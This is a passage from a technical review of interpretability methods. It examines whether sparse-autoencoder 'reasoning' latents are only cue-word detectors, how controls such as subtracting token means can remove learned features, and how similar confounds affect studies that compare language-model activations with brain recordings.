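| Model | Configurations | Large effect ($d \geq 0.8$) | Any effect ($d \geq 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 39–66% | 72–90% |
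| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 1–2% | 43–56% |

In two more runs, which ranked the candidates by other measures, 95% and 96% of the candidates showed an effect. These runs bring the total to 22 configurations. The published range of 45–90% comes from the 14 configurations in the first three rows. In those, 44% of the latents showed a large effect, 12% a medium one, 18% a small one and 26% none.

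Choosing the best of eight alterations adds little error, since with 500 samples on each side a $d$ of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. The bigger weakness is that a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect. If activations were normally distributed, an altered sample would have a higher activation than an unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a $d$ of 0.8. Calling a latent "activated" by the tokens can therefore mean anything from a slight shift to a strong response.

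The comparison also lacks a control with random tokens. Ma and colleagues break down the results for only one configuration, in which putting the tokens in front worked best for 70% of latents. Early positions have unusual activations in many models, so putting three arbitrary tokens in front might also raise the activations of some latents.

### What a response to injected tokens shows

Suppose three latents have the following average activations on four kinds of text, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout:

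| Latent | Reasoning with "wait" | "wait" without reasoning | Reasoning without "wait" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the word | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Detects the word, mainly in reasoning | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to both | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Contrastive selection compares the first column with the last and can't distinguish the latents. Injection compares the second column with the last, which gives the three latents $d$ values of 5, 1 and 2. All three count as token-driven, but only the top one is unaffected by context. The same-token comparison, between "wait" in reasoning and "wait" elsewhere, is needed to tell them apart.

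In Ma and colleagues' data for layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B with the mathematics corpus, injection raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. But a few very active latents dominate that average. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 for reasoning text. The remaining gap could come from context or from other cue words, and this configuration has the largest share of context-dependent latents in the main set.

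The injection experiment therefore shows that the latents with a large effect do not respond only to reasoning. They could still respond to a word in combination with its context, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations.

### Paraphrases and counterexamples

Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of the context-dependent latents in each configuration, 248 in the main set, with the help of Gemini 3 Pro. The procedure for each latent had four steps:

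1. Gemini received the latent's top tokens and some reasoning passages on which it fired strongly, and proposed what the latent detects.
2. It wrote five passages that fit this description but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning passages that keep the meaning.
3. A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the latent exceeded half its highest activation on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if the latent stayed below 5% of it.
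4. Gemini repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind, and then classified the latent.

None of the 248 latents passed, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Another 117 latents from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 failed.

Some of the published counterexamples depend on what counts as reasoning. One latent fires on first-person plans for ironing shirts, which Gemini classifies as text without reasoning, but Wang and colleagues list planning among their reasoning relations. In another case, the first-person narrator of the original passage works out that a problem about stickers calls for subtraction. The paraphrase has the same arithmetic but only states that subtracting gives the answer. It contains no deliberation, so a latent for deliberation could reasonably not fire on it.

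The search also shows that counterexamples exist but does not measure how common they are. A latent that fired on 95% of reasoning passages and 1% of others might still fail, because Gemini wrote its passages to exploit the latent's weak spots. That is fair for the strict definition of a reasoning feature, but a positive control would make the test more convincing. For example, running the same procedure on latents whose meaning nobody disputes would show how often it rejects a good one.

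Ma and colleagues' explanation is that sparsity favours a stable cue over varied behaviour. An earlier section worked through this for a sparsity penalty, and a TopK code has the same bias. With 32 active latents and 900 directions of variation, the 32 largest coordinates hold only about 22% of the squared length of the varied part, while the code keeps a strong cue in full.

The weak point is the model of reasoning activations as $a v_1 + b g$, where $g$ is random and averages to zero. This assumes that reasoning activations have only the cue in common. If they also shared a direction for reasoning itself, the same argument would predict that a sparse code keeps it. The derivation explains why SAEs would miss reasoning that has no shared direction, but gives no evidence that reasoning lacks one.

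### The case for reasoning latents

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave the fullest defence of reasoning latents in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, which predates this criticism. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. They chose ten words typical of such text, scored each latent by its activity in a window around those words, and gave lower scores to latents that respond to only a few of the ten. From the 200 highest-scoring latents, they picked out 46 by hand as signs of uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

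They offer two arguments that go beyond correlation. Amplifying single latents improved the model's results, in the best case from 53.3% to 66.7% on a mathematics competition and from 93.2% to 95.4% on a set of 500 problems. They also report that the latents exist in the reasoning model but not in its base model.

Neither argument rules out a cue detector. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a latent for "wait" makes the model produce the word more often, which can lengthen and change its answers even if the latent represents nothing else. A latent for "wait" in the sense of reconsidering could also appear only after the model is trained on text full of that usage. The improvement was four more correct answers on the competition's 30 problems, and it came from the best of seven latents. In Ma and colleagues' own test of three latents in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy stayed the same or fell,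 in one case from 37.9% to 13.6% on science questions.

They also ran the injection test on the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained, and 59–77% of the candidates responded. But those candidates were chosen by contrastive selection, so the 46 hand-picked latents remain untested.

Wang and colleagues accept the criticism of token-level SAEs but argue that it does not apply to a different SAE. They searched for latents for five relations, including backtracking and causal explanation, and fixed each latent and its threshold before testing. They then tested the latents on rewrites that keep the relation without the cue words, and on others that keep the cue words without the relation. This measures how often each latent fires in the cases that contrastive selection leaves out.

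The summary score averages the share of cue-free passages that a latent detects and the share of cue-only passages that it ignores. A latent that never fires would score 50%. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of an SAE that reconstructs a chunk and predicts its neighbour scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. The chunk-level SAEs therefore do better, but their summary scores are less impressive than the 66% for backtracking alone.

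### When to choose texts instead of subtracting

Choosing the texts is better than correcting the activations when the original selection of texts caused the confound, as with "wait" in the reasoning texts, because no calculation on the activations can supply the missing cases. It is also better when the word is an input to the feature, as "not" is to negation, because subtraction could remove the feature too. Balanced texts also suit nonlinear probes and SAE latents, where token information can remain after subtraction.

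Subtraction is the better choice when there are no labels to balance, as in training an SAE, or when the claim is about ordinary text, including its rare words. A result from minimal pairs or nonsense sentences needs another test before it can be extended to web pages. The two controls are easy to combine when the texts allow both. For example, a probe trained on minimal pairs can be tested on natural sentences after subtracting the token means. If it fails there, it probably relied on a regularity specific to the pairs.

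## Testing whether a control has removed learned features

A control can remove both the confound and the feature a researcher is looking for. Subtracting token means removes every average difference between tokens, including differences that the model computed from the surrounding text. Researchers need to know how much of the feature their control removes before they conclude from a null result that the model lacks it.

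### How much of a feature lies between tokens

The law of total variance divides the variance of a feature $f$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid w]\big).$$

The first term of the sum is the average variance among occurrences of the same token type $w$, and the second is the variance between the types' averages. Subtracting each type's mean sets the second term to zero and leaves the first unchanged.

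Suppose "defendant" and "player" are equally common in a corpus, and a feature has strength 1 in legal text and 0 elsewhere. Legal text contains 90% of the occurrences of "defendant" and 10% of the occurrences of "player". The feature is then present in half of all occurrences of the two words, so its total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 0.25. Within each word the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1$, or 0.09. The remaining 0.16 comes from the difference between the two words' means, so subtracting the token means removes 64% of the feature's variance.

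This holds however the model computes the feature. A model could recognise legal passages only from the surrounding words, and the average strength on "defendant" would still be 0.9, because the word occurs mostly in legal passages. The loss depends on how unevenly the feature is spread over words in the text. For two equally common words whose rates add up to 1, the share lost is the squared difference between the rates, which is 4% for rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and 96% for rates of 0.99 and 0.01.

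After the subtraction, "defendant" has a value of 0.1 in legal text and −0.9 elsewhere, and "player" has 0.9 and −0.1. Legal text still has positive values and other text negative ones, so without noise a probe could classify every token correctly. But 90% of the tokens now lie within 0.1 of zero. If the activations contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the subtraction lowers the best possible accuracy from 84% to 62%.

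Subtracting unigram activations can remove much less of the feature. If the model uses only the surrounding words, "defendant" by itself after a beginning-of-sequence marker doesn't trigger the feature, and the subtraction leaves all of the 0.25 in place. A real model probably associates "defendant" with law even without context, so the loss would fall somewhere between the two cases. Researchers can calculate the variance split for any probe score or SAE latent before they apply a control. Estimating the type means from separate text keeps noise in the means from counting as a difference between words.

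### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Dooms and Wilhelm ran into this problem with some early tokenized SAEs for GPT-2 small, in which they removed the unigram directions from the encoder's input. They would expect a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to fire on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", using each word together with those before it. Without the unigram directions, such latents tended not to fire on these words, which made them harder to interpret. Dooms and Wilhelm mentioned this in an online discussion without giving counts, so the evidence is anecdotal.

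This may have happened because the encoder adds up evidence from the current token and from the context, and a latent fires only when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose "Gate" contributes 0.5, the preceding "Golden" contributes 0.5, and the threshold is 0.7, so the latent needs both words to fire. Because "Gate" is an input to the feature and not a confound, removing its contribution stops the latent from firing on "Golden Gate", even though the model has recognised the name.

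The method published in *Tokenized SAEs* avoids this problem because its encoder still receives the whole activation.

### Planting a feature of known strength

Nobody knows the true strength of a natural feature, so a loss is hard to measure directly. A researcher can get around this by adding an artificial feature to real activations:

1. Choose a direction $v$ of length 1 and a strength $s$, such as one standard deviation of the activations along $v$.
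2. Choose which tokens carry the feature. In one run, choose them at random. In another, make the feature common on some words and rare on others, as in the legal example.
3. Add $s\,v$ to the activations of those tokens, both in the text under study and in any text that supplies the token means.
4. Apply the control with and without the planted feature, and take the difference between the two results, so that whatever the real activations contain along $v$ cancels.
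5. Project the difference onto $v$, regress it on the presence of the feature, and divide the slope by $s$. The result is the share recovered.

A good control should recover at least 0.95 for a feature planted at random. Token-type means estimated on the same text only just reach this threshold with 1 million tokens and 50,000 types, because each type's mean absorbs some of the planted feature.

When the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, subtracting type means should recover 0.36. A clearly lower figure means the control removes more of the feature than the variance split predicts. A higher one means some of the difference between token types remains, for instance because of shrinkage. Planting the feature only in the text under study would invalidate the test, because the type means would not include the feature and the control would appear to do no harm.

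When a control deletes directions, the test result depends on the direction in which the feature is planted. Deleting 300 of 4,096 directions removes about 7% of the squared length of a feature planted in a random direction. A real feature may lie much closer to the deleted directions, so the test should also use learned directions, such as a probe's weights or an SAE latent's decoder direction. Even then, a control could pass the test and still damage a curved representation like the one for character counts, because a planted feature lies along a straight line.

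### Checking features whose answer is known

Researchers can also test a control on natural features if they already know which ones it should preserve. Whether "the" appears in mathematical prose and which language surrounds a comma depend on context, so the control should preserve these features. Whether a token starts with a capital letter depends only on the token type, so the control should remove this feature.

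The researcher trains probes for context features and token-bound features on ordinary text, before and after applying the control. The researcher then tests the context probes on a set in which each word occurs equally often with and without the feature. The control passes if the context probes score as well on this set after the control as before, within their confidence intervals, and if a linear probe refitted to the token-bound features scores close to chance on new documents.

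The probe can't use the token to predict the label on the balanced set, so losing a useful word cue can't explain a lower score there. In the legal example, with the same noise as before, the AUROC on balanced text falls from 0.92 to 0.86 after the subtraction. The subtraction uses averages from ordinary text, where most uses of "defendant" are legal, so it pushes legal and non-legal uses of different words closer together.

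The test has to pool many words, because comparing occurrences of a single word would not reveal this damage. The control subtracts the same vector from every occurrence of "defendant", so the difference between its legal and non-legal uses doesn't change.

### Putting the activation back into the model

To test whether a control has removed something the later layers use, a researcher can replace the activation at one layer with the controlled version and measure the next-token loss. It's better to replace activations at only a few tokens per text and record the loss at those positions, because otherwise the altered activations also disturb predictions at later positions.

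Subtraction will almost always raise the loss, since the current token helps to predict the next. The comparison therefore needs an estimate of how much the loss rises when only the token is hidden. One option is to replace the token's embedding with the average embedding at the input and let the model run normally. Suppose the loss is 2.5 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms) for the unmodified model and 3.6 with the token hidden. A loss of about 3.7 after subtraction suggests that the control removed little besides the token. A loss of 5 suggests that it also removed context or produced activations unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

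A reasonable pass mark is a loss increase at most 1.1 times the increase from hiding the token. Researchers should also compare the loss increase with that from random changes of the same size, as Belrose and colleagues did when they erased part of speech.

Adding a token's mean back after subtracting it restores the original activation exactly, so subtraction loses no information for an analysis that also uses the token. Deleting directions removes context that can't be reconstructed from the token. To test how much this matters, a researcher can put the token's average back into the deleted directions and measure the model's loss again. Any increase that remains comes from lost context, and it should be no larger than the increase from deleting the same number of random directions and restoring their averages in the same way.

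Explained variance can't replace this test, as ReSAEs showed by explaining less variance than ordinary SAEs while giving a lower prediction loss.

### Strengthening the control step by step

Researchers can also use the series of unigram, bigram and trigram controls from an earlier section to check whether a control removes too much. They should refit the probe after each subtraction and plot the results for a token-bound feature next to those for the feature under study.

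Some decline is to be expected, since the variance within bigrams can't be larger than the variance within single tokens. Suppose the previous word divides the occurrences of "defendant" into halves with legal rates of 1.0 and 0.8, and those of "player" into halves with rates of 0.2 and 0. The variance within groups falls from 0.09 to 0.08, so the share of the feature that survives falls from 36% to 32%. We can conclude from this that the previous word carries some information about legal text, but not whether the model relies on it.

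The test compares the measured decline with the decline that the variance split predicts. A feature passes if it follows the prediction and stays well above the token-bound feature at every step. An unpredicted sudden fall at bigrams suggests a problem with the control, such as noisy means for rare word pairs. If the split does predict the fall, adjacent words largely determine the feature, which isn't enough to dismiss it.

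### Brain recordings as an outside check

Neuroscientists use language model activations to predict brain recordings from people reading or listening. They fit a regression on some of the recordings and score it on the rest. These studies face the same confounds as probing, but the language model wasn't trained on the recordings, so the recordings offer an independent test of what information a control leaves in the activations.

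In *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022) tried to isolate the meaning that words have only in combination. For example, "Mary finished the apple" implies that she ate it, although no word says so. They took ELMo's activation after each word of a text and used ridge regression to predict it from the fixed vectors of 25 consecutive words. The residual, which is the part of the activation the regression failed to predict, still predicted brain recordings.

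Nine people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, one word every half second, while an fMRI scanner measured blood flow in their brains. The full activation predicted responses in all eight regions the researchers examined, but the residual predicted them only in the anterior and posterior temporal lobes. The temporal lobe result held with GPT-2 instead of ELMo, and in six other people watching a film. A regression on 25 words is a strong control, but the residual still contained something related to brain activity.

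It is uncertain what the residual contains. The regression removes only linear effects, so a nonlinear function of a single word could survive it and account for some of the predictions. In Nature Computational Science's *Peer Review Information* for the paper, two referees asked more broadly for evidence that the residual represents combined meaning at all, and one suggested testing whether it distinguishes word senses or who did what to whom. Toneva and colleagues responded by showing that the residual doesn't depend strongly on any individual word, which checks that the confound is gone but not that the feature of interest remains. They also pointed out that a list of what the residual contains wouldn't show which part predicts brain activity. To find out, researchers would have to regress out each property in turn and see whether the prediction gets worse.

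The full activation also predicted recordings of the brain's magnetic fields (MEG) from eight people who read the same chapter, but the same residual did not predict them at any point in time. Toneva and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that MEG may not pick up the process that maintains combined meaning. One referee objected to drawing such far-reaching conclusions from a null result with eight participants. The researchers found the same null result with GPT-2 and in one further person who listened to 70 minutes of stories, which makes a fluke less likely but adds little statistical power.

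The control itself could also be responsible for the null result. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, compared prediction scores on MEG recordings instead of subtracting anything. Contextual activations predicted the recordings better than word embeddings, and the gain peaked about one second after the word appeared. Toneva and colleagues' recordings end about one second after the last word that their context activation covers, so they may have missed part of this effect. A difference of scores is also a weaker control, because it probably includes information about earlier words, which the regression on 25 words removes. The gain is therefore compatible with both explanations of the null result.

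The correlation between neighbouring words can also mislead brain studies that don't control for earlier words. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* concerns the finding that a word's vector predicts brain activity recorded before the person hears the word. The preceding word, which the person has already heard, could explain this, so the finding doesn't establish that the brain anticipates the next word.

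**Simple features that explain most of the fit**

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three sets of brain recordings from an influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which had found that GPT2-XL predicted brain activity better than 42 other models. In the largest dataset, people read short passages while a scanner took one image per sentence. This dataset covered two experiments, with nine and six participants.

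Feghhi and colleagues didn't alter the activations. They fitted a regression on simple features of the text, added GPT2-XL's activations, and calculated how much of the model's fit the simple features had already covered:

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple + model}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}.$$

They then added more complex features one group at a time:

| Features in the regression | Share of GPT2-XL's fit, experiment 1 | Share of GPT2-XL's fit, experiment 2 |
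|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Adding static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Adding word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Adding sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Sentence position and length are represented by just five numbers per sentence. Together with static word vectors, they account for more than four fifths of the fit. Word senses and sentence structure both depend on context, so the last two rows measure which learned features matter and aren't controls for input statistics. GPT2-XL's fit was also small, at 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in the held-out responses.

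An untrained GPT2-XL also predicted the recordings, and sentence position and length accounted for 98.4% and 100% of its fit. Feghhi and colleagues explain that an untrained network can represent length because its first MLP layer adds a vector with a positive average to every token, so the sum over a sentence grows with the number of tokens. Applying a control to an untrained network is therefore a useful further test, because any signal that remains comes from input statistics the control missed.

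How the researchers split the data mattered as much as the features. Earlier studies of these recordings had put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test data. With that split, an artificial model that only marked nearby sentences as similar predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. Feghhi and colleagues therefore held out whole passages, which reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers.

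*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to dozens of models on the same three datasets. Both papers come from the same group, so they aren't independent confirmation. Position, word rate and, where they helped, static word vectors accounted for more than 80% of GPT2-XL's fit on every dataset. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved the prediction in about 3.4% of the small brain volumes in the passage dataset and 4.7% of the electrodes in another.

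These percentages don't mean that 80% of GPT2-XL's match to the brain is confound. In the first experiment of Feghhi and colleagues, the average $R^2$ was 0.0315 for GPT2-XL, 0.0285 for the simple features (position, length and static vectors), and 0.0362 for both together. Of that total, 0.0077 is unique to GPT2-XL, 0.0047 is unique to the simple features, and 0.0238, about two thirds, is shared. The formula for $\Omega$ counts the shared part as belonging to the simple features, just as subtracting token means attributes the 0.16 in the legal example to the words.

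Controlling for position can also remove the effects of learned features such as syntax. Hadidi and colleagues built a representation of syntax by averaging a language model's activations over sentences with the same grammatical structure but different content words. Position and word rate accounted for over 80% of the brain activity that this representation explained, so controlling for these two simple features would remove most of the apparent contribution of syntax in this dataset.

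We can't tell from the recordings how to divide the shared part. In the dataset of single sentences, many sentences have similar structures, and activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as readers build up the meaning. Hadidi and colleagues say it's unclear whether position predicts these responses because the brain represents position, because meaning accumulates with position, or both. Separating these explanations would require texts in which position and accumulated meaning vary independently.

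### Ranking the controls

The table orders the main controls by how much of a learned feature they can destroy, from least to most. The order matters only when the feature is correlated with tokens. If the feature is spread evenly over words, every method except deleting directions leaves nearly all of it in place.

| Control | What it leaves intact | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Compare matched texts or occurrences of the same token | The whole activation, and the full difference between contexts | Results that apply only to common words or unnatural sentences, and cues in neighbouring words |
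| Add the token to the probe's input (conditioning) | The whole activation | Crediting shared information to the token |
| Give an SAE a token table in its decoder | The encoder's view of the token and its context | Latents that still depend on the token, and learned facts about a word hidden in the table |
| Subtract the unigram activation | What the typical context of a word adds | Losing what the model has learned about the word alone, and leaving some token information in place |
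| Subtract the type mean | All variation within a token type | Losing everything that differs on average between words, 64% in the legal example |
| Subtract a prediction from several tokens | Effects of more distant text, and of word combinations if the prediction is additive | Losing negation, names and words split into several tokens |
| Delete the directions that identify tokens | Whatever lies outside those directions | Losing context that shares them, up to the whole activation if the deletion is complete |

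Conditioning is preferable to subtraction because researchers can still analyse the activation differently later. However, it can discount a single feature just as much. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a regression that already includes the token attributes 64% of the feature's variance to the token, the same share that subtracting the type mean would remove.

Using both the unigram activation and the type mean as controls is useful because they produce different errors. If a feature remains after subtracting unigram activations but disappears after subtracting type means, its strength depends on the contexts in which each word usually occurs. Comparing the same words in balanced contexts can then show whether the model responds to those contexts or only to the words.
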